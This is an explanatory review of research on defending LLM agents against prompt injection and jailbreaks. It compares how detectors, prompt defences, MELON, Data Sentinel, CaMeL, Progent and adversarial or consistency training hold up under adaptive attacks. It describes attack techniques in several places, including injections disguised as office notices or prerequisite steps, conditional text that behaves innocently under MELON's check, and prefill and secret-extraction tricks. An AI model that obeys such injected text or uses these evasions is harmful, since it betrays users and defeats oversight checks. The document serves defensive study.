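| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

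Even with no defence, the fixed attack failed 70% of the time on Gemini. On GPT-5 Mini it failed every time, with or without a defence. A defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score on GPT-5 Mini when tested with that attack.

### Text added to the prompt

Spotlighting adds special markers that separate trusted text from outside data, and tells the model which to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request.

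Excluding GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack's lowest success rate against either defence was 1%, against Spotlighting on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. That model's developers had already trained it to resist injections, and the fixed attack succeeded in only 5% of cases without Spotlighting. The search succeeded in 99% of cases on the same model. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely lowered even the fixed attack's success rate.

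Most of the successful attacks didn't try to distract the model. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help against this, and may even give it more reason to take the supposed step. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

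The researchers conclude that added prompts don't make a model more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results don't fit this conclusion very well, because Spotlighting cut the search's success rate there from 75% to 47%. Sampling error over 80 cases wouldn't explain a drop that large, but each search ran only once, and the researchers say that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too.

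RPO, the third defence of this type, is meant to stop jailbreaks. It uses optimisation to find a prompt that blocks a set of known attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt.

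Many of the texts that got through read like ordinary office notices. In one, a company policy supposedly required staff to delete a certain temporary file whenever they moved a meeting. Nothing in the notice shows that the user never authorised the deletion, so a detector that blocked it would also block many genuine notices.

As the table shows, PIGuard resisted the attacks best. It stopped every fixed attack and limited the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much but stopped far fewer attacks. It also mistook some of the secrets the attacker was after for attacks and deleted them, so the researchers left those cases out. PromptGuard barely affected task completion but stopped almost no attacks. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks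 either.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a similar result for Attention Tracker, a detector that had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it missed 69% of the injections in a different dataset, and all of them when the attacker changed only the separator tokens.

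OpenAI gives a more general reason to expect this. Once an injection resembles social engineering, detecting it is the same problem as detecting a lie, and the detector often lacks the context needed.

### Hidden checks

The last two defences run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the suspect data that follows. If the model repeats the key, the data passes. If something in the data stops the model from following its instruction, the key doesn't appear and Data Sentinel flags the data. The original paper reported that it missed almost nothing, even against some adaptive attacks.

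Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model to turn a request for sentiment analysis into one for spam detection, or the reverse. The attack redefined the target model's task so that a label for one question became the answer to the other, rather than telling the model to drop its task. It evaded the Data Sentinel defence every time, and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker model had been given the methods section of the Data Sentinel paper. Its early attempts all failed, then a few partly worked, and it quickly refined those.

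MELON looks for tool calls that don't depend on the user's request. After each step, it runs the model again with the request hidden but the tool outputs kept. According to *MetaPI* (2026), the second run presents those outputs as the contents of a file. If the shopper's assistant proposes the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it must have come from the page.

MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, but its check relies on an injection having the same effect in both runs. The search described earlier was an attack on MELON running on Llama 3.3 70B, and it succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with it. Without the information, the search found texts that happened to work only in the normal run. When the design was provided, the search soon produced conditional instructions that told the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising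 a file. Keeping the second prompt secret would make this harder, but probably not by much, given the 76% success rate without information about the defence.

### The human attackers

In the online contest, where people together succeeded in every scenario that the search also attempted, the organisers ran matching challenges with and without each defence. Participants didn't know which was which. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

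| Defence | Submissions that worked, no defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Three of the five defences seem to have helped the attackers, but it is more likely that different people attacked the defended and undefended versions, or that attackers used what they had learned from one against the other. Each row also covers only one user task and one attacker's goal, so the rows are weak evidence of which defence is better.

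MELON probably made each attempt less likely to work. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But people still beat MELON 69 times, and it made no visible difference on one setting of GPT-5.

GPT-5 did much better than the Gemini models. In the Protect AI challenge, attacks on it succeeded so rarely, if at all, that the success rate rounded to 0.0% both with and without the detector.

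### Objections and later tests

The typical successful search took far fewer than the 800 queries allowed per case, a limit that could be criticised as more than a real attacker would get. Excluding failed searches, the median was between 14 and 46 queries on Gemini and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. A limit of 50 queries would therefore have left at least half of the successes on Gemini in place. A stronger objection is that the searches used confidence scores, which someone attacking a product usually can't see.

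The figures also can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Data Sentinel were tested on different benchmarks and against different attackers from the rest. Even the AgentDojo results come from one search per case, so the gap between PromptGuard's 94% and Model Armor's 90% means very little.

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors may still be worth having against unskilled attackers. Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are crude, and a low-overhead filter that caught them would be useful. On AgentDojo, however, PIGuard was effective against the fixed attack and PromptGuard had low overhead, but none of the four detectors had both qualities.

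A newer method, PromptArmor, may come closer. It uses a language model to inspect each tool output and delete only the passage that looks like an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared it with other defences on a recent base model. No attack worked on the original benchmark cases, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 20% with MELON and 7.5% with PromptArmor. Utility with PromptArmor stayed at 90%. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were only 40 cases, so the results for MELON and no defence probably differed by one case. The attacks weren't adapted to the defences, and PromptArmor could do worse against an attacker who searches for ways past it.

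Two other retests are less favourable to MELON. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attacks on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 40 cases where it was known to be vulnerable. PIGuard and MELON did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks against the strongest of the older defences succeeded up to 50% of the time.

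*MINE* (2026) tested MELON on question answering. Few attacks worked, but only because MELON threw away the text that contained the answer, and accuracy fell to 9.8% on one set of questions and 0.86% on a version with longer documents. MELON checks for tool calls, which suggests it wasn't designed for question answering. Both papers also propose their own defences, so their authors have a reason to choose tests that make older ones look bad.

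### Keeping a secret in the prompt

Deep and colleagues tested a narrower kind of protection. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so this was direct prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and chatbot, with its safety filters off. Each leaked secret scored 0.3, and the persona's name and phrases from the prompt scored less. A leak counted as critical if its total score was at least 0.9.

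| Configuration | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | | Whole prompt leaked by round 9 |
| Input checks | Fixed patterns and a language model screen each message | Critical leak in round 39 |
| Security rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | Critical leak in round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | Critical leak in round 84 |
| Stated hierarchy | The prompt gives itself priority over the user | Critical leak in round 247 |
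| Sandwiching | Rules at both ends of the prompt | Critical leak in round 277 |
| All of these defences together | | Small leaks in 500 rounds |
| Output check | Code blocks any reply that contains text from the prompt | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All of these defences and the output check | | No leak in 500 rounds |

The attacks that worked often asked the chatbot to use the secrets, for example in a programming task, instead of stating them. A rule against revealing credentials doesn't clearly cover that. The output check searches for a short list of strings, regardless of why the model wrote them, so it doesn't have to anticipate the many ways an attacker could ask for a secret.

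Deep and colleagues repeated the 500 rounds three times for each of the two configurations with an output check, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would be 30,000, so one of the numbers in the paper is wrong or covers only one configuration.)

That perfect record follows almost automatically from how the researchers scored leaks. They counted a leak only when a reply contained the exact text of a secret, but the output check had already blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, which included the secrets. Neither the check nor the scoring would have caught a secret that was encoded or spelled out one character at a time, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Their result usefully shows that the defence blocks exact copies of the secrets, but it doesn't show that the defence prevents leaks in other forms.

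The result in the seventh row is also better than the paper's summary suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined the defences that rely on the model and left out the output check, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.10, too low for even one secret. The summary says that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. The combined test was a single run, and a longer one might have produced a different result.

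With their normal safety settings and no other defence, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked itself in this test, so part of Claude's advantage could come from a weaker attacker. The safest option, regardless of model or filter, is for the developer to keep the credential in a separate service that the model calls, so the prompt contains no credential to leak.

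### Pop-ups with a hidden destination

Attacks on agents that operate a browser can work without any suspicious text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of ten websites, including Walmart and the BBC, and put a pop-up on each page. The pop-up asked for something ordinary, such as signing in, passing a security check or allowing notifications, but its button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file. The button's address was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that used only the screenshot couldn't determine where the click would lead.

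The researchers tested two agents, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One agent worked from screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into the fake login form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence intervened.

The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence and up to ten evaluations per page. It could reword the pop-up and change the background, but could not change the button's destination or the user's task. The table gives success rates for the original pages, then for the adapted ones.

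| Defence | What it does | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| WARD-2B | Classifies the page as harmful or harmless | 91.5% → 96.1% | 87.0% → 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual complexity and its wording | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
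| ICD | Adds examples of cautious reasoning to the prompt | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |

Across all the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents. This is close to the rate with no defence, when the agents fell for about 90% of the original pages. Most of the defences had barely lowered that rate even before the attacks were adapted, so adaptation made a large difference to only three of them. It weakened two of those three much more on one agent than on the other.

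SnapGuard's good initial results were partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from its visual complexity check, which was triggered by plain borders in the screenshots. On the screenshot-only agent, SnapGuard let 76.7% of the runs that could reach an attacker's page reach it, then stopped all of them because the page looked too simple. An attacker who can change the background has a fairly obvious way to avoid this check.

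Zhang and colleagues also tried older pop-ups that state the harmful task openly. On these, WARD-2B cut the success rate for the agent with page elements from 35.1% to zero. On the new pages, the rate with WARD-2B was 87.0% even before any adaptation. A different style of attack was enough to defeat WARD-2B, so even a fixed attack set can expose a weak defence if it includes kinds of attack that are new to the defence.

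Some of the protection came with false alarms. On harmless pages, SnapGuard raised none, but DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs when the agent had the list of page elements. Retraining WARD-2B on the new attack pages cut the attack success rate to zero for both agents, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The success rates given for before retraining are those of the original pages, so the zero probably doesn't reflect attacks adapted to the retrained model.

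With every defence, pages that had worked on Qwen also worked more than 80% of the time on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. All three models are small, and the test doesn't show how a flagship model would do. It also counts any text typed into the login form as a success, whether or not the text was a real password.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Most of the defences above depend on a model detecting an attack, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that the model doesn't detect. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and to use ordinary code to restrict what it can do next. OpenAI compares this to customer support, where a company expects some customers to fool its staff, so it caps the refunds each employee can give.

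Unlike a detector, such limits apply to actions. An attacker can word an order to send an email in many ways, but carrying it out still requires a call to the email tool, where the code can check the recipient regardless of how the order was worded.

*CaMeL* separates the plan from the untrusted data. Suppose the shopper asks the assistant to compare two blenders on a page and email the result to their sister. CaMeL first has a model turn that request into a short program that fetches the page, writes the comparison, looks up the sister's address and sends the email. The system reads the page only after the program is complete, so a line on the page telling the assistant to search the inbox can't add a step.

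CaMeL also labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The software that runs the program checks those labels before each tool call, so it can block any call that uses an address from the page as the recipient.

Narisetty and colleagues report from the original paper that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within the threat model set by CaMeL's designers. CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. It completed none on AgentDyn, where every task requires replanning. *The Devil is in the Context* found that CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but a utility of only 27.5%.

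*Progent* restricts permissions instead. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, and blocks calls that the task doesn't need. If the shopper only wants a comparison, the rules can forbid email. But when the task involves email, an attacker may be able to reach their goal with calls that the rules allow.

*Confirmation* leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI doesn't publish figures for how often Safe Url catches an attack.

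| Limit | What it guarantees if it works as designed | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plan and data labels (CaMeL) | Outside text can't add steps, and data goes only where its labels allow | Wrong content in a permitted step, some indirect leaks | 7 points of utility on AgentDojo, all of it on AgentDyn |
| Restricted permissions (Progent) | The agent can't make a forbidden call | Misuse of permitted calls | About 19 points in the test by Narisetty and colleagues |
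| Confirmation | The listed actions don't happen silently | The user may approve a harmful one | Interruptions, and users who stop reading the requests |
| Output check | Listed strings don't leave in that channel | Encoded or reworded secrets | Blocked replies |

These guarantees depend on CaMeL's labels being assigned correctly at the start. If a shopper pastes a stranger's text into their own message, that text gets the user's authority. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways to leak information indirectly. In one, an attacker causes an error at a chosen moment, and the fact that the program stopped reveals information.

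Progent has a weakness of another sort. A language model writes its rules and, in the default settings, can widen them after reading tool outputs, so an attacker can aim at that model. Narisetty and colleagues tried this, with an injection that described the attacker's action as routine and already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and part of AgentDojo, and averaged three runs:

| | ASR | Utility under attack |
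|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to follow the injection. So Progent may have held because the attack was weak. They tried a single hand-written template with no search, on a model that followed none of the injections in the office environment even without a defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its authors' company is building a product on this type of defence.

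Defences that enforce limits in code haven't yet been tested against attacks like those that broke the nine defences above. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL because its plan is complete before the agent reads the injection, so most of their attacks would have failed automatically. This counts in CaMeL's favour, but they add that such defences suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would use tasks in which the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads.

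### Why a hint still gets through

The blender page calls product B the best but contains no instructions. The assistant fetches the page and writes a comparison, as the shopper wanted, using only tool calls that are in CaMeL's program and allowed by Progent's rules. If the hint changes the assistant's recommendation from A to B, the only damage is a wrong sentence in the reply, so neither defence has a forbidden action to block.

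As Narisetty and colleagues note, CaMeL's designers say they don't try to prevent text-to-text attacks, in which text the model reads changes the text it writes. A hint of this kind can have a large effect, as did the dog's opinion that Guo and colleagues put in a retrieved excerpt. Checking where that text came from would not have helped, because the model needed to read the excerpt to do its job.

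A hint can also affect actions when the user leaves a choice to the agent. Suppose the shopper asks the assistant to buy whichever blender is better. The program now contains a purchase, and the product name has to come from the model's reading of the page. Text on the page can't add a second purchase or change the delivery address, but it can determine which blender the assistant buys. If the assistant asks the shopper to confirm that they want B, the shopper will probably say yes, because they didn't know which blender was better.

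## Why training on known attacks may not stop new ones

Limits enforced in code can't stop every hint or injection, so the model itself has to resist some of them. Developers try to build this resistance through *adversarial training*, which means training the model on attacks. The trained model usually resists attacks similar to those in its training data, but attackers can use different ones.

### Training on attacked inputs

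Suppose a developer wants to protect the shopping assistant. They run it on the blender page without the injected line and record what it does. Then they add the line about forwarding the order confirmation and train the assistant to do the same as before. *StruQ* is a defence of this kind. It uses *supervised training*, in which the model learns to copy correct responses. If $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, and $H'_t$ is the model's whole input at that step, including the injected line, training minimises

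$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes the recorded action. An action with a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a 90% probability adds 0.1, so the loss falls as the assistant learns to behave as if the line weren't there.

*SecAlign* uses *preference training*. For each attacked input, the developer supplies one response that does the user's task and one that follows the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

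In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies no response at all. The agent attempts the task and a program scores the finished run. He and colleagues write the reward as

$$r = \Phi_u\,(1-\Phi_{adv}),$$

which is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An assistant that ignores the injected line but gives up before comparing the blenders scores 0, the same as one that sends the email. The reward therefore gives no direct information about which mistake to correct.

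Both supervised training and reinforcement learning can make an agent less useful. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one collection of attacks, its benign utility fell from 40.2% to 15.5% with supervised training and to 29.9% with reinforcement learning. Some of the trained model's apparent resistance to attacks could be due to this loss of ability.

Developers can also train a model on the instruction hierarchy itself, using examples in which less trusted text conflicts with more trusted text. In 2026 OpenAI published IH-Challenge, a dataset for this training. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS-20B was also trained on the hierarchy, but in He and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks hijacked it in 47.3% of cases on average, and a genetic search hijacked it in 92.5% of cases in a harder set. These figures don't show how well IH-Challenge works, because the model is older than the dataset.

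### Consistency training

Consistency training applies the same idea to hints and jailbreaks. The developer takes a *clean* prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and makes a *wrapped* version by adding a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option. The model then learns to respond to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one. The training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, so nobody has to write the correct response.

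Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Training on outputs, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, is supervised training with the model's own clean answer as the text to copy. Training on activations changes the model's internal state instead. Its loss is

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\left(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\|^2\right].$$

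$h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the list of activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $p$. The second term comes from the original weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means training treats it as a fixed target. The loss is the squared distance between the two lists, averaged over layers and positions. With only two activations, (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (1.3, 1.6) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

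The comparison only makes sense where the positions match, so Irpan and colleagues apply the loss only to the text that both prompts end with. That includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but very little if the cue comes after it, like the opinion of the dog or the professor. This is an obvious weakness, though the method still reduced some jailbreaks that add text at the end.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching the activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copying. Copying a single layer raised this to only 65%, so the loss covers all layers.

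The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The last two rows use harmless prompts that look harmful, so a low figure there means the model refuses too often.

| | Untrained | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy without a hint (MMLU) | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
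| Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs nearly eliminated the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts it had previously answered. Output training improved resistance to hints by only 3 points, and the change from activation training was within the margin of error. Gemini already resisted most of these hints, and weaker models gained more. Gemma 2 27B's resistance, for example, rose from 70.4% to 80.0% with output training and to 82.4% with activation training.

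In both the training and the hint test, the hint was a user suggesting a wrong answer. Only the questions were new, so the test measured whether the training carried over to other questions, not to other kinds of hint. The jailbreak test mixed jailbreaks from the training with unseen ones, and the results don't separate the two. Neither test included an adaptive attacker.

Consistency training also can't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with. If the model complies with a harmful request when asked plainly, training can make it comply consistently. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to avoid this, keeping only requests that the model refused in their plain form.

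### Cues that differ from the training cues

A later method makes the model learn from its own mistakes instead of copying a fixed answer. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model answer the wrapped prompt freely at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token $y_t$ of that answer:

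$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{wrapped}) - \log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{clean}).$$

If the model gave a token a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, $\delta_t$ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes that token less likely. Training therefore corrects the answers the model currently tends to give, including bad ones that are not among the recorded answers.

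Averaged over three models, the rate of giving the user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after ordinary output training and 8.1% after the new method. When Han and colleagues subtracted how often each model chose the same wrong option without a hint, only 1% to 3% was left, so most of the 8.1% isn't due to the hint. But the test again used new questions with the same cue format.

The jailbreak tests also included attackers that could adapt. Each trained model faced a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker, trained against it with reinforcement learning. Output training and the new method had performed almost equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which succeeded 0% to 4% of the time against output training and 0% to 1% against the new method. The trained attacker succeeded about 12% of the time against Qwen3-4B with output training, where the fixed set had never worked,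 and 0% against the same model with the new method. Against the untrained models, it succeeded 97% of the time on average.

The paper gives three different figures for the attacker's average success rate against output training: 5% in the results section, 13% by implication in the abstract, and 87% in the introduction. The results for individual models are consistent with 5%. That average is low partly because one model, gpt-oss-20b, had stopped working properly. After output training on jailbreaks, it scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

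In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested cues that differ in kind from the training cues. They trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem at a time and then measured the others. One problem was the *prefill attack*, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply as if the model had already agreed to help. Another was a conversation in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers, which leads Gemma models to write text that resembles distress.

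| Trained against | Shift towards the user's wrong answer (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Extra compliance caused by prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 52 points |
| Users' wrong answers | 0.04 | 47% | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection | 0.94 | 87% | 40 points |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of a user's wrong suggestion, although the training data contained no such suggestions. But training the model to stay calm under rejection raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training seems to transfer when the two situations call for the same response.

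Jailbreak training didn't even reduce jailbreaks here, although Irpan and colleagues had used the same method on the same model and cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two studies differ in how they trained and tested the model, and it isn't clear from either which difference matters. The table also covers only one model, and one row is for training on activations while the others are for training on outputs. It is therefore better evidence that transfer can fail than evidence of when it will fail.

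### Trained defences under adaptive attack

Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, are meant to stop prompt injection. *Circuit Breakers*, a jailbreak defence, trains a model to divert its internal activations away from harmful output. The designers created the training attacks for these defences with a mixture of fixed rules and optimisation.

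| Defence | Adaptive attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning, to make the model output a set phrase | Worked in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Genetic search on AgentDojo | 96% ASR, against a reported 2% for fixed attacks |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning, on harmful requests | 100% ASR |

Most of the successful attacks imitated a system prompt. One that worked on StruQ included the false claim that the software receiving the answer needed a validation word on the first line. It combined two old ideas, role imitation and a false requirement. The models had apparently learned from training to ignore certain injected texts, not to give tool output less authority in general.

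The rise from 2% to 96% reflects repeated attempts as well as new wording, because the search made up to 800 attempts at each case and only the best one counted. Even so, a defence that fails in nearly every case gives little protection against an attacker willing to search.

### More attacks and a weaker agent

One response is to collect more attacks with a program that finds them automatically. He et al. tested whether this works by comparing two such programs, *RL-Hammer* and *PISmith*. Both train an attacker model with reinforcement learning, and developers can keep every successful injection as training data.

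PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked Qwen3-4B for 250 training steps on the 560 cases in AgentDyn. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282, although RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.8% of the cases, and RL-Hammer in 33.4%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the agent on each collection of injections. They tested both copies on AgentDojo with three attacks that neither copy had trained on: a fixed attack that imitates role tags, a tree search and a genetic search.

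The agent trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst-case attack success rate, the highest among the three attacks, was 19 of 40 cases (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other agent.

With only 40 cases, the 95% intervals are wide and overlap, running from about 33% to 63% and from 16% to 43%. There could still be a real difference. Both agents faced the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be a better test, but the paper gives only the totals. If the same attack was the worst for both agents, and the second agent failed wherever the first did, the gap of eight cases would be hard to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.008). If instead only the second agent failed in 14 cases and only the first failed in 6, the same gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

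The cases are also not a random sample. He and colleagues chose ten from each AgentDojo environment in which a fixed attack had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, preferring those where the agent had also finished the user's task. This avoids making 250 attempts on cases where the agent never reads the injection, but the resulting rates don't estimate the ASR over the whole benchmark. All ten Slack cases have the same attacker goal, and the 40 cases cover only 17 goals.

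The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised training and with a second model. The last column gives results for the attacks that their program, PIPETTE, collected.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
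| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. But each test case counts for 2.5 points, so the gaps outside the first row are only one or two cases. If the two collections were equally good, at least three of the four setups would favour RL-Hammer's by chance about 31% of the time. The evidence that training on more attacks can make an agent worse is therefore thin, though there is better support for the weaker claim that finding more attacks doesn't reliably make it safer.

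### Varied wording and repeated strategies

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse, meaning that the extra attacks mostly apply old strategies to new tasks. For example, a thousand injections may share few words because each names a different task, but if they all claim that the user's task is already finished, they train an agent against only one strategy.

Both programs encourage variety only in the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer gives its variety bonus even for superficial changes. PISmith rewards less predictable word choice, but it reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed, which weakens the pressure on the attacker model to keep exploring.

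PIPETTE rewards new strategies directly:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. The software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 building blocks from which it can approximately reconstruct them. Each block stands for a strategy, such as presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.
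3. When a new injection works, a larger language model compares it with the five most relevant blocks and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. The software rescales this to an *explainability score* (ES) between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker model earns a *coverage reward* for whatever the known strategies don't explain:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{adv}\,(1-\text{ES}).$$

A successful injection with a rating of 2 has an explainability score of 0.25 and earns a coverage reward of 0.75. The coverage reward is 0 if the injection fails or fully repeats a known strategy, whatever its wording. The attacker model still gets a separate reward for every successful injection, including repeats. Every 25 steps, the software rebuilds the blocks but keeps the old descriptions, so the attacker model can't earn the coverage reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

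To test the suspicion about repeated strategies, He and colleagues used the same score to measure how well the strategies in each collection explained the role-tag attack, which none of the programs had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but a language model assigned the scores and nobody has checked them against human ratings.

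PIPETTE's collection also differed in ways other than strategy. It was the largest, with 8,299 injections from Qwen3-4B. Its attacker practised on 12 cases at each step, with six attempts at each case, while the other two practised on four cases, with 16 or 32 attempts at each. Any of these differences could have helped the trained agent, and He and colleagues don't claim that coverage is the only cause.

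### What the 0% to 10% result measures

The full version of PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent has to check in its written reasoning whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. To tell the agent which part of a run went wrong, PIPETTE then scores every token by comparing two prompts:

$$r_{\text{tok}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{told to obey it})}.$$

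A token that begins a call to the email tool gets a negative score because it would be more likely under the instruction to obey, while a token that continues the blender comparison gets a positive score. These prompts exist only during training, when the developer knows which text is the injection.

On Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks produced most of the security gain, cutting the success rate of the role-tag attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. These additions lowered it further to 1.4%. They had a larger effect on benign utility, raising it from 59.8% to 65.0%, compared with 61.9% for the untrained agent.

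He et al. then ran both searches against three other models, using the same 40 cases. SecOPD, one of the defences they compared, also trains an agent on its own responses, which are scored by a copy of the agent that sees the tool output without the injection.

| Model | Training | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
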